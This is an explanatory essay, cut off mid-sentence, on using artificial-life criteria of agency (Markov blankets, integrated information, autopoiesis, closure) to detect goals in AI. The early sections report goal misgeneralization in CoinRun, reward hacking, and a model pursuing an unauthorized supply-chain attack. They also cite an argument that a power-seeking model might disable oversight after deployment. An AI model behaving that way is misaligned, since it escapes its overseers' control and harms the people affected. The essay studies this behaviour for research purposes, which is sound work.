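# Using criteria of agency from artificial life and origin-of-life research to detect goals in AI

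## What is being looked for, and in which system

Artificial life research studies lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry. Origin-of-life research studies how chemistry first became biology. Researchers in both fields may have to recognise living or purposeful systems unlike any they know, so they and theoretical biologists have proposed tests that start from measurements. One checks whether a network produces its own parts (autopoiesis), another counts the steps needed to build an object (assembly theory), and others check whether a goal would explain what a system does. A system can pass, fail or get a score on such a test, or criterion, and the result counts as evidence of agency, life or selection.

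Trained neural networks pose a similar problem, because the people who make them often cannot say what goals the networks have, if any. A system is goal-directed if its behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome, even as circumstances change. To have agency, it must also be a distinct entity that acts on its surroundings by its own standards of success. Usage of "agent" varies. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, notes that some roboticists call anything that responds to its environment an agent, while biologists usually require the system to help keep itself in existence. There is no settled way to attribute goals to AI, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

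### Same behaviour, different aims

Training acts on behaviour. It makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and several different aims can produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

The standard example comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to get past the enemies and obstacles to reach it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour throughout training, so nobody could have told by watching which one the network had learned. Placing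 the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. That fix is easy if you know which two aims to separate, but nobody has a list of the aims to separate for a large model working on open-ended tasks.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, considers a coding model that earns reward by passing tests and pleasing an automated grader. The model might want reward itself, or something close to it. It might want something remote, such as long-run power, and score well because good scores get it deployed. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow drives that happen to fit the training tasks. If there is one best way to behave in training, all three kinds of model would behave that way. After release, the first would probably keep pursuing whatever gets scored, the second might try to disable oversight, and the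 third could do almost anything, including carry on as before. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, applies this point to reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the job. It notes that people see plenty of reward hacking but often don't separate the behaviour from the motive. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) created a laboratory version by blending two policies into a small language model. Rewarding the model on questions with one label cut its accuracy on the same questions with another label from 40 per cent to zero.

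Detecting goals in AI is now a practical problem. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a misconfiguration had given its Claude models internet access during security tests, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without it. The company enlisted the evaluator METR to investigate independently. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an inquiry into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a software supply-chain attack that nobody had authorized. Investigators in such cases can read transcripts of what the model did, but they have no agreed method for inferring what it was trying to bring about.

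### Weights, activations and agents

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network produces an output, a formula scores it, and a small change to the weights makes better-scoring output more likely. The weights stay fixed after training stops. Activations are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input.

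A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Each run is called a forward pass. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that these passes are linked through attention, a mechanism that retrieves vectors stored at every layer for earlier tokens. A later pass therefore draws on the model's earlier workings as well as on the visible text. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links. Even a single answer can contain something that looks like steering. In an experiment the paper describes, Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". Activations representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the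 second line, and then biased the wording toward that ending.

A language-model agent is the same network run in a loop with a task, tools and some form of memory. It might spend hours reading files, running programs, checking error messages and trying again. Its actions change its surroundings, and it receives those changes as new input.

### Which thing is "the AI"?

A claim that an AI has a goal could be about the weights file, which a company can release or a thief can copy. The file does nothing by itself and does not change in use. The claim could also be about one computation, a single forward pass on particular chips. Hardware is a poor boundary, because providers spread one conversation over several servers and run many conversations on one chip. The philosopher Jonathan Birch nevertheless counts individual passes among the few plausible candidates for a conscious subject, because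 he thinks too little connects one pass to the next for anything to persist across them. Beckmann and Butlin think the attention links between passes answer this argument.

The claim could also be about one running conversation. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that we are talking to virtual entities tied to a conversation's thread of memory. For Beckmann and Butlin, the individual would end before the conversation does if the provider swapped in another model halfway. The new model cannot use the old one's stored vectors, so it has to reread the transcript and may well finish the rhyme with a different word. They also take seriously the persona, a stable character that a model can adopt in many conversations and that a hostile user can sometimes make it drop.

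Using AI models as agents creates more candidates for the system to be examined for goals. *The Pando Problem*, an online discussion of AI individuality, describes applications in which several "subagents" share a context, work under different instructions and leave notes for whatever runs next. The broadest candidate is the series of models. Developers train a model, test it, keep or discard it, and train another, and this process can favour some traits over others even if no model in the series lasts a year.

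The same criterion can give different results for these systems. One criterion is whether a system holds something steady against disturbance. An agent told to keep a website running meets it, but the weights file does not, since nothing in the file responds to anything. Another criterion is whether selection shaped the system. The weights and the series of models look like good candidates for this one, but a single conversation does not, since a user simply started it.

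### Questions about life and questions about aims

Most of the biological criteria test whether something is a single thing, whether it maintains itself, or whether selection shaped it. For AI, the question is usually what outcome the system steers toward. Something can easily meet one of the biological criteria without steering toward any outcome. Selection shaped the snail's shell, and a pebble is a single thing, but neither steers toward anything.

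If you know that something is an organism, you usually know roughly what its goal is. Ball reports that many theorists treat self-maintenance as an agent's ultimate goal. James DiFrisco, a theoretical biologist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* as a critic of talk about biological agency, says the goal is whatever aspect of fitness a behaviour serves. You can't infer a network's goal in the same way, even if you know what it was rewarded for. The CoinRun player, for example, was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to move to the right.

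The habit of treating these as one question comes partly from a short paper that tried to define purpose without mentioning life. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that forecast where a plane would be when a shell arrived. The paper became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.

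Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, consider only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal organisation. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches some definite relation in time or space to another object or event. They admit that this definition is vague, even "operationally largely meaningless", and tighten it with negative feedback, in which the object's distance from the goal controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo meets the tighter definition. A clock isn't purposeful at all, because its movement, though orderly, has no final condition. A snake striking at a frog has a purpose but uses no feedback during the strike, which is too fast for any signal to correct. They also distinguish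 feedback behaviour that involves prediction, such as a cat running to where a mouse will be, from behaviour that doesn't, such as an amoeba following a source.

On this account, a system can have a purpose without being alive or having a self worth preserving. A torpedo has one even though it destroys itself when it succeeds. But negative feedback also keeps a body's temperature steady, which the body needs to survive. If feedback is the mark of purpose, self-maintenance can start to look like the basic form of purpose, and measurements of one can be mistaken for measurements of the other. Leaving out a system's inner organisation made this confusion easier, because examining that organisation can help show where a goal comes from and what it serves.

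### Five test systems

Applying every criterion to the same few cases, including some where there is little dispute about the answer, helps keep the questions separate.

| System | Steers toward an outcome? | Keeps itself going? | Shaped by selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes, more food | Yes | Yes, natural selection |
| Hurricane | No | Yes, for days | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, a set temperature | No | No, a person designed it |
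| Language model giving one answer | In question | No | Training shaped the weights |
| Language-model agent on a task | At least partly, toward the task | Not usually | Training shaped the weights |

The bacterium senses whether food is getting more or less concentrated and adjusts how often it turns, but Ball points out that the stimuli alone do not fully predict its path. The hurricane is included because it keeps its form while matter and energy flow through it, a resemblance to life that physicists often emphasise. Yet, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "hurricanes just are." The thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Its goal is about as clear as a goal can be, but that goal came from whoever turned the dial, and the thermostat does nothing to preserve itself. A detector should still find the goal, or "target" for anyone who denies that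 a thermostat has a goal in any serious sense.

The two language-model cases are the only ones in which nobody can name a goal beforehand, though the written task given to the agent is a useful clue.

### Being wrong in both directions

A false positive is a report of a goal where there is none. For example, hurricanes die out over land or cold water, so the long-lived ones in the records are those that stayed over warm sea, and a careless analyst could conclude that hurricanes seek warmth. Analysts can guard against this error with a null model, an explicit account of what the data would look like if there were no goal. For hurricanes, the null model is a whirl of air that drifts with the surrounding winds and fades when it loses its heat supply. If this model produces the same tracks, the tracks are no evidence that hurricanes seek warmth.

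A test for goals gives a false negative when it misses a goal the system has. In a broth with the same amount of food everywhere, a bacterium swims as if at random, and a thermostat does nothing in a room that is already warm enough. Goals show in behaviour when something disturbs the system or gives it a choice, so a recording made without either can miss them. A test can also miss a goal that the system pursues badly. Arghal and colleagues set a language-model agent, built on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, to walk across a grid to a goal square, and trained a probe (a small model that reads a given quantity from activations) to recover the agent's internal map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, about 58 per cent on average were right on the recovered map. Those may be sensible steps by an agent with a poor picture of where it was, although some bad steps would look right on a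 wrong map by chance.

The same experiments included a decoy. When a locked door was in the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal steps went toward the key. By comparison, up to half of all random steps on an open grid bring a walker closer to any given square. In a cleaner test, the agent could choose between two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, where indifference would give about half, so it does seem to be drawn to the key. Judged against the written task, a detector that reports "wants keys" is making an error. But Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, the detector has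 found something real that the prompt left out.

A null model can also be too easy to beat. Another probe predicted the agent's next moves from its activations, and got the first move right 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. But routes across a grid often run straight for several squares, so predicting the same direction again would also beat random guessing. The CoinRun study used a better null model, an agent that can't see the coin and collects it only by accident. The real agent missed the coin less often than that, so saying that it just goes right is a slight exaggeration.

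### What a useful detector must do

A criterion has to run on data that people can get. Networks have a large advantage over bacteria here, because a developer can record every activation, replay the same input a thousand times and alter any number along the way. Outsiders usually get only the text. Several biological criteria also call for things that networks do not obviously have, such as a death rate or a physical boundary, so someone must choose a substitute before the calculation can start. Even with full access, a probe can detect information at a place where the network does not use it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations to move the agent or its goal on the internal map, changes at a single layer, at the positions they had been reading, had no effect on behaviour.

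A goal detector must also classify known cases correctly. If it cannot distinguish a bacterium from a hurricane, its result for a language model is worth little. One that misses a thermostat's goal may still be a good test for life, but not for goals.

A method for detecting goals also has to identify which goal a system has. A score for "how agentic" a system is would not have helped with CoinRun, because the player pursued a goal competently throughout and the problem was which goal it pursued. The player could have been going right or heading for a tall, left-facing wall, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first description. They also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so the answer depended on which part of the player one examined.

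## Finding the boundary of an individual

The CoinRun player's goal depended on which part of it one examined, and nearly every biological criterion runs into a version of this problem. Before you can ask whether a system keeps something steady, or uses information about its surroundings, you have to say where the system ends and the surroundings begin. A thermostat, its heater and the room together keep their own temperature steady, but the thermostat alone just flips a switch. Biologists can usually skip this step because a bacterium comes with a membrane, but a language model doesn't come with an obvious boundary.

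Choosing an individual's boundary by hand is quick, but the result may then depend more on that choice than on the system. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer the boundary from data. Some look for processes that enable one another (operational closure), and others pick whichever system depends on the most information about its surroundings. Others look for a Markov blanket (a statistical boundary) or for a set of parts that constrain one another.

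### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside it statistically independent of what is outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains Markov blankets with a burglar alarm, an example adapted from Judea Pearl, who introduced the term in 1988. The alarm responds to movement, which a burglar or a cat might cause. A power surge can also set it off, and a neighbour phones if it rings. The blanket around "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. If you know all four, the phone call adds nothing to your estimate of whether anything moved. The surge belongs in the blanket because it is another possible cause of the alarm. If the alarm rang and there was no surge, something probably moved. In any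 diagram of one-way influences without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston defines a thing as a system that has a Markov blanket and has settled into a steady pattern of activity (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*). The blanket has sensory states, which the inside does not influence directly, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. In a bacterium, the cell surface would be sensory and the protein filaments beneath it active. Friston derives the free energy principle from this definition. According to the principle, the inside of any such thing behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside. It does so by reducing "free energy", which sets an upper limit on how surprising the sensory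 input is.

Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* turned this into a detection procedure, which Bruineberg and colleagues go through step by step. Friston simulated a soup of particles with short-range forces, and stopped a third of them from exerting electrochemical force on the others. He recorded which particles influenced which, and took the eight most densely coupled as the inside. The blanket consisted of the particles that influenced those eight, the particles the eight influenced, and any other particles that influenced that second group. Everything else was outside. On a plot of the soup, the blanket looked like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues are unimpressed by the resemblance, because when forces act only at short range, the particles that influence a cluster will mostly be the ones around it. They add that the analysis ignored the Newtonian forces in the same simulation,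 and that a different threshold for what counts as an influence would have changed the result.

A more basic problem with using the principle as a test for goals is that everything passes. Friston and colleagues hold that "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence", and they infer a system's goal states from its steady pattern of activity. Roughly, a system's goal is to be in the states where it is usually found. By that standard the hurricane seeks warm sea, so the test cannot distinguish it from a bacterium.

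### Is there a blanket to find?

Blankets might still be useful for finding boundaries, if systems have them. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's papers had relied on two definitions of a blanket without showing how they relate. Under the first, the inside and the outside never act on each other directly. Under the second, the states of the inside and the outside are, in the long run, statistically independent given the state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that meet each definition but not the other. They also gave a counterexample to the original "free energy lemma", the step that leads from blankets to inference. Friston and colleagues replied that some of these points were correct but that none refuted the principle, which applies only where both definitions hold. They conceded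 that the early papers had not made this explicit.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how often both hold in the simplest case they could, linear systems with random noise and weak influences between the parts. To a good approximation, the dependence that remains between inside and outside once the blanket's state is known equals each blanket variable's influence on the inside multiplied by its influence on the outside, summed over all the blanket's variables. It vanishes if each variable influences only one side, or if the terms cancel. The dependence arises because inside and outside both carry traces of the blanket's recent past, which its present state does not fully reveal. Exact blankets therefore appeared only in a narrow range of settings. The theory's other requirements forced the influences between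 system and environment to be symmetrical, which is unusual for living things.

Aguilera and colleagues' second objection matters more for goals. Even where a Markov blanket exists, the mathematics describes an average over many possible histories, while a single system's behaviour depends on its own history. They compare this to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which tells you very little about what a particular organism will do next.

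Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and derive the conditions under which it does. Large systems in which each part interacts only with its neighbours may nearly always meet these conditions, though it is an open question how many real systems are like that. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the critics' derivations are largely correct, but conjectures that the principle survives if one works with whole histories instead of momentary states. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) makes the stronger claim that, as the number of variables grows, essentially all systems will have blankets "in the appropriate sense". That would save the principle, but it would make blankets useless as a test for individuals, because having one would not distinguish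 a neural network from nearly any other large system.

Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating a blanket in a diagram as a boundary in the world. In their example, the knee-jerk reflex, either the patient's own motor command or a doctor's hammer can trigger the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. A blanket drawn around the motor command includes the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of the same effect, yet the hammer is not part of the patient's boundary. If the tendon is added to the diagram, it replaces the hammer in the blanket, which shows that the boundary depends on how finely the modeller drew the diagram. A commentary printed with the paper adds that the more exact methods need the system's full equations of motion in advance, and that anyone who already has those equations can learn little more from a blanket.

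Some defenders of the free energy principle answered that the Markov blanket is a single mathematical object used in different settings. Bruineberg and colleagues reject this in *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), their reply to 35 commentaries. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Seth, Korbak and Tschantz prefer a continuum, on which a modeller starts by treating the blanket as only a tool and justifies stronger claims by adding detail about the causal mechanisms. For detecting goals in AI, a tool would be enough, provided that the boundaries drawn with it help to predict something.

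### Detecting boundaries that move

Beck and Ramstead (2025) take roughly this view in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They concede that blankets are far too common, since every snapshot of every microscopic element has one. To choose among them, they prefer the division that gives the simplest account of the whole system.

They also define blankets over histories. If you know everything the boundary did over time, they argue, you can treat the inside and the outside as two separate systems driven by a known input. (This works if the inside and the outside push on different parts of the boundary. If both push on the same part, knowing what it did links them again, just as a ringing alarm links movement and power surges.)

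The algorithm needs readings over time from many small elements, such as the positions of particles. It then works as follows:

1. Assume that a few hidden variables sum up the environment, the boundary and the inside, and that the inside and the environment never influence each other directly.
2. Give every element a label at every moment: environment, boundary or inside. The label determines which hidden variables drive that element's readings. An element can change its label, but it cannot get from the environment to the inside without passing through the boundary.
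3. Estimate the labels from the current guess at the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, then the rules by which both change. Repeat.
4. Do all this at least ten times, and keep the run with the best score. The score rewards fit and penalises complexity.

Beck and Ramstead tested the new algorithm on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method, which assumes a fixed Markov blanket, found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with the boundary appearing briefly at each collision. In its second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, and a swinging ball counted as environment on one side and object on the other.

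The second was a burning fuse, which critics had cited as a hard case because a flame keeps moving into new material. The algorithm labelled the flame as an object with a front and a back boundary, and stopped labelling an object when the flame went out. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored worse.

The third was the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles in one region for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in the left region, "environment" in the right one, and "boundary" as it crossed between them. The last was Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which randomly arranged particles form something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five: a disordered state, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus.

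The flame result is impressive, and the method looks promising for hurricanes, which are also patterns that move through matter. The Lorenz result is more worrying because that system contains only one thing, yet the algorithm reported its two modes of behaviour as an object and its environment. If run on a network's activations, it might label writing code and writing prose in the same way. The mathematics also treats the two sides of a boundary alike, so it cannot be used to identify which side is the agent. Beck and Ramstead claim only that the labels are useful for prediction and compression, not that they have metaphysical significance, and they warn that this version, which assumes linear dynamics, is not reliable for prediction.

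They do offer something closer to a test for goals. Two systems count as the same type if their boundaries behave in the same way over time, whatever is inside. An observer can use that behaviour to work out a policy, a rule for what the system does given what it has sensed so far. Under further assumptions, systems whose boundaries have the same long-run statistics also have the same reward function. But a CoinRun player that was seeking the coin and one that just went right could count as the same type until someone moved the coin.

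### Layers and transcripts

Neural networks contain many Markov blankets. In a simple layered network, each layer receives input only from the layer before it, so once you know the activations of layer 10, knowing those of layers 1 to 9 doesn't help you predict layer 11 or any later layer. Every layer between the first and the last is therefore a blanket between the layers before it and the layers after it. A language model also has a blanket at each of these layers, but it has to include the vectors for all the tokens.

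None of these boundaries marks off an individual. Beck and Ramstead make the same point about a grid of connected nodes, whose many Markov blankets exist "solely by virtue of the topology". An untrained network with random weights, used as a null model, has exactly the same blankets as a trained one, so these blankets can't be evidence of anything the network learned, including goals.

The text so far is another Markov blanket. If the weights and sampling settings are frozen, it determines the model's probabilities for the next token, so knowing who typed the prompt or what the model computed on an earlier pass wouldn't improve a forecast of the rest of the answer. Unlike a cell membrane, which separates inside from outside, this boundary separates earlier from later. Friston and colleagues note that the present state of any process without hidden memory is a blanket between its past and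 its future, and they distinguish this from the blankets their principle is about.

The text can also screen off what an investigator is looking for. For example, Claude's plan to end its line with "rabbit" followed from the weights and the text, so someone who had both and could run the model would not forecast its output any better if told about the plan. Yet the plan biased the wording. A variable can have a large causal effect even when statistical independence shows that it adds no information. Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022), in *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing*, complain that loose definitions of Friston's blankets obscure this difference between observing a system and intervening on it. With a neural network, a developer can intervene by holding the text fixed and changing the activations.

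A language-model agent has a more natural boundary. Tool results and user messages come in, like sensory states, and tool calls and replies go out, like active states. The text so far no longer settles what the agent will do in an hour, because that depends on files it has yet to open. The full record of its inputs and outputs is a better guide. An investigator still has to decide whether the agent's notes file belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. And if a human colleague edits a document that the agent is also editing, the colleague's edits become part of the agent's blanket, as the hammer became part of the patient's. This boundary is useful for choosing what to log, but it doesn't reveal what the agent is trying to do.

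### Parts that constrain one another

The second approach starts from causes. In *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017), the neuroscientist Larissa Albantakis asks what it would take for a system to have goals of its own, rather than goals an observer ascribes to it for convenience. She studies "animats", small simulated creatures whose circuits evolve. An animat moves left or right to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid those of size 3. Its brain has at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Albantakis and her colleagues started with brains that had no connections and ran 50 separate populations through 60,000 generations of mutation and selection. By the end, 13 populations had reached a perfect score.

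Six of those 13 had evolved feedback, in which hidden elements influence one another in a loop. The other seven were feedforward, meaning that signals run only from the sensors toward the motors. Albantakis compares one brain of each type. Both do the task equally well, and "it tries to catch small blocks" describes both.

She tells them apart using integrated information theory, which assigns a set of elements a number, Φ (phi). The calculation sets the system to every possible state with equal probability and measures how much the current state of each element, or group of elements, narrows down the system's possible previous and next states. Φ is roughly the least information that can be lost by cutting the set in two. It exceeds zero only if every part both constrains the rest and is constrained by it. The individual is whichever set has the highest Φ among those that overlap, so the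 calculation determines where the boundary lies.

No animat as a whole counts as an individual, because its sensors receive no input from inside it and its motors have no effect there. In the brain with feedback, two hidden elements form a tiny entity with its own border. The feedforward brain contains no such entity, only what Albantakis calls "a cascade of switches". She concludes that whether goals mean anything to a system depends on what the system is and can't be determined from what it does. She doesn't attribute goals to the two-element entity either, because goals would take "an enormous amount of mechanisms" and it has at most three.

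Requiring integrated information (Φ) above zero may or may not be right as an account of having goals of one's own, but as a test for goal-directedness it misses some goal-directed systems and includes some that have no goals. The feedforward animat catches every small block and avoids every large one, yet its Φ is zero. A thermostat whose sensor simply drives its switch also has zero Φ, because its only feedback runs through the room. Two switches that set each other would have Φ above zero, though they have no goal. Albantakis found that a harder task, with four block sizes, favoured more integrated brains, so high Φ may be a sign that a system evolved under demanding conditions with few parts to spare. But she accepts that a feedforward circuit could in principle do any task, given enough elements and time.

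This is a problem for using Φ on language models. Within one forward pass, signals go only from lower layers to higher ones, so Φ is zero however capable the model is. This follows from the architecture, without calculating Φ. The calculation would be impractical for a large model, since eight on-off elements have 256 joint states to test, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

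When the model runs in a loop, a late layer can influence an early one only through the token that the software picks and adds to the text. The vectors stored for earlier tokens also influence later passes, but only from lower layers to higher ones. The influence is therefore circular, and Φ could be above zero, only if the text counts as part of the system rather than its surroundings. In principle, comparing Φ across the candidate systems would settle where the boundary lies, but nobody could do the calculation for systems that large. It is also unclear what to measure, because Albantakis requires information to have a physical mechanism behind it, and a chip uses the same circuits to compute one layer after another. The score might then belong to the chip, and be much the same whether the chip was running a language model or a spreadsheet.

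Giving the model tools and files doesn't change the answer for the model itself. The feedforward animat was already in a loop with its world, since each step left or right changed which sensors the block activated, and it still scored zero. Such a loop does change behaviour, though. An agent that reads an error message and tries again is using negative feedback, so it meets Rosenblueth and colleagues' narrower definition of purpose.

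## Systems that produce themselves

A bacterium makes the molecules of its own membrane, and the membrane holds the bacterium's molecules close enough together to keep reacting. Markov blankets and Φ don't reflect this, because neither depends on how a boundary formed. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made self-production the core of their definition of life.

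Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, sorts most scientific definitions of life into lists of ingredients and lists of characteristics, such as growth and metabolism. Maturana and Varela instead described a form of organisation, which they called autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components interact to continually regenerate the network, and they also mark it off as a unit in space. A car factory does not regenerate itself, as *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) points out, because it produces cars and not more factories.

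The system must also produce its own boundary. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, roughly equates autopoiesis with "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". Collective autocatalysis means that a set of chemicals speed up one another's production. In a test tube, these chemicals don't produce their own boundary, because the glass holds them together.

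Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, simulated a minimal self-producing system. Particles wander over a grid. A catalyst turns some of them into links, the links bond into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. Unconverted particles can pass through the ring but links can't, so spare links collect inside. Links in the ring decay at random, and when one does, a spare link can fill the gap.

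When Barry McMullin reviewed the algorithm published in 1974 to rebuild the model, he found significant discrepancies between it and the published results. In *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis* (1997), McMullin and Varela traced these discrepancies to a missing rule, which they recovered from unpublished source code. The rule stops spare links from bonding with one another near an existing chain, which leaves them free to make repairs. The ring's self-repair therefore depended on a detail of the simulated chemistry that the 1974 paper left out.

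### Processes and constraints

Operational closure is a more general condition than autopoiesis. It requires each process in a system to be enabled by other processes in that system, but it does not require a membrane, so software could in principle qualify.

Brown and Vittadello (2025), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, define closure precisely enough to check. They represent each process as a point and draw an arrow from one process to another if the second would not be happening without the first and the two physically interact. The system is closed if every process has at least one arrow coming in and at least one going out. They also prove that any closed graph contains a cycle and that the smallest closed graphs are simple cycles, so we can look for closure by looking for cycles.

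Candles, tornadoes and hurricanes pass this test. In a hurricane, warm air rises and lowers the pressure at the surface, which draws in more air across the warm sea, and that air rises in turn.

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio set a stricter condition in 2015, the closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process while staying much the same over the time the process takes. Blood vessels, for example, constrain the flow of blood, although they grow and change over longer periods. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) summarises closure as a condition in which constraints such as enzymes, membranes and regulatory circuits are each regenerated by processes that depend on the others. Brown and Vittadello note that candles and tornadoes do not necessarily meet this condition. A hurricane probably doesn't either, because it produces neither the sea surface nor the Earth's rotation,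 which both shape its winds.

### The glider

The most complete worked example of closure comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off and all update together. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, an on cell stays on if two or three are, and every other cell is off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on. It changes shape and, after four steps, reappears one square away diagonally. The pattern persists although the cells that make it up keep changing.

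Beer first examined the glider in these terms in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul worked out the glider's whole organisation and used it to calculate what a glider can survive.

A process is one application of the rule to one cell. It can turn the cell on, turn it off, keep it on or keep it off. The resulting state forms part of the neighbourhood for processes at the next step, so each process helps to enable later ones. At the glider's edge, some neighbouring cells belong to the surroundings and could be in either state. Beer and his colleagues handle these with "partial processes", each of which marks some cells as unknown and represents all the processes that fit the known cells.

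The resulting graph has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes have incoming links but no outgoing ones. They concern cells that the glider sheds as it moves, and Beer and colleagues count these processes as waste, outside the closure.

They derive the limits of survival from this graph in three stages:

1. Fit the processes together like a jigsaw, since linked processes must agree about the cells they share. They fall into sixteen sets, one for each form a glider can take (two shapes, four orientations and two mirror images).
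2. Replace each set with the glider form it describes, and merge the links between any two forms into a single transition. This gives a chart of which form can follow which, with six classes of surroundings that trigger the transitions.
3. Treat any surroundings that are not on the chart as fatal, and count.

The count covers a region of 78 cells, made up of the glider, the cells around it and a second ring beyond those. The second ring is included because a glider can move into cells whose next states depend on that ring. Of the arrangements with a glider at the centre, 183,360,743,800,832 keep it alive for the next step and 143,876,619,822,432,256 destroy it, so it survives in about 0.13 per cent of them. That figure gives every arrangement equal weight, as if the surroundings were random noise, whereas a glider on an empty grid goes on forever.

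Researchers usually choose a model's limits of survival in advance by naming what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called essential variables. The glider's limits instead follow from its own organisation, and the cells that matter differ from one transition to the next. Researchers must still choose what counts as death. Beer and colleagues count any disruption, and they say the limits would change if a glider that immediately re-formed counted as surviving.

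### Closure without regulation

The glider produces itself and has exact conditions for survival, but it does nothing to meet them. It can't sense the second ring of cells, which helps determine whether it survives, and it never turns away from an obstacle. Closure therefore isn't enough for goal-directedness. If it were, the glider would have the goal of surviving, but none of its behaviour is organised around that outcome.

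Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that Maturana and Varela's theory needed an additional concept, which he called adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limits of its viability from changes that move it away from them, and acts accordingly. For example, a bacterium does this when it turns more often as food gets scarcer.

Beer and colleagues point to earlier models in which an adaptive system could rely on a proxy instead of sensing those limits, though its behaviour might then be more fragile. The bacterium, for example, responds to changes in food concentration but does not sense how close it is to death. A proxy can stop matching what it stands for, as happened in CoinRun when the coin was no longer at the right-hand end of the level.

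Adding adaptivity brings the criterion much closer to a test for goals, since it requires behaviour that changes with circumstances and serves an outcome. But that outcome is always the system's own survival. A thermostat has a goal, but it fails the criterion because that goal is not its own survival.

### A test for closure

The glider's rules are known exactly. For cells, robots or software, an investigator has to find out by experiment what depends on what. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose six steps:

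1. Declare what you are trying to explain, the scale and period, the supposed boundary of the system and what counts as its survival.
2. Separate the constraints from the faster processes they channel, and estimate how long each constraint lasts before something must renew it.
3. Draw a graph of what produces, maintains, repairs or adjusts what, and record everything that comes from outside.
4. Disturb each constraint. Check that the effect is the one the graph predicts, and that it isn't just general damage.
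5. Interrupt a constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way around it.
6. Repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries, time scales and ways of dividing up the system.

They also offer a score, the Semantic Closure Index (SCI). It covers only "interpreters", the constraints that give signals their effects. In a cell, the machinery that reads genes is an interpreter, and the genes carry the instructions for building that machinery. The index is:

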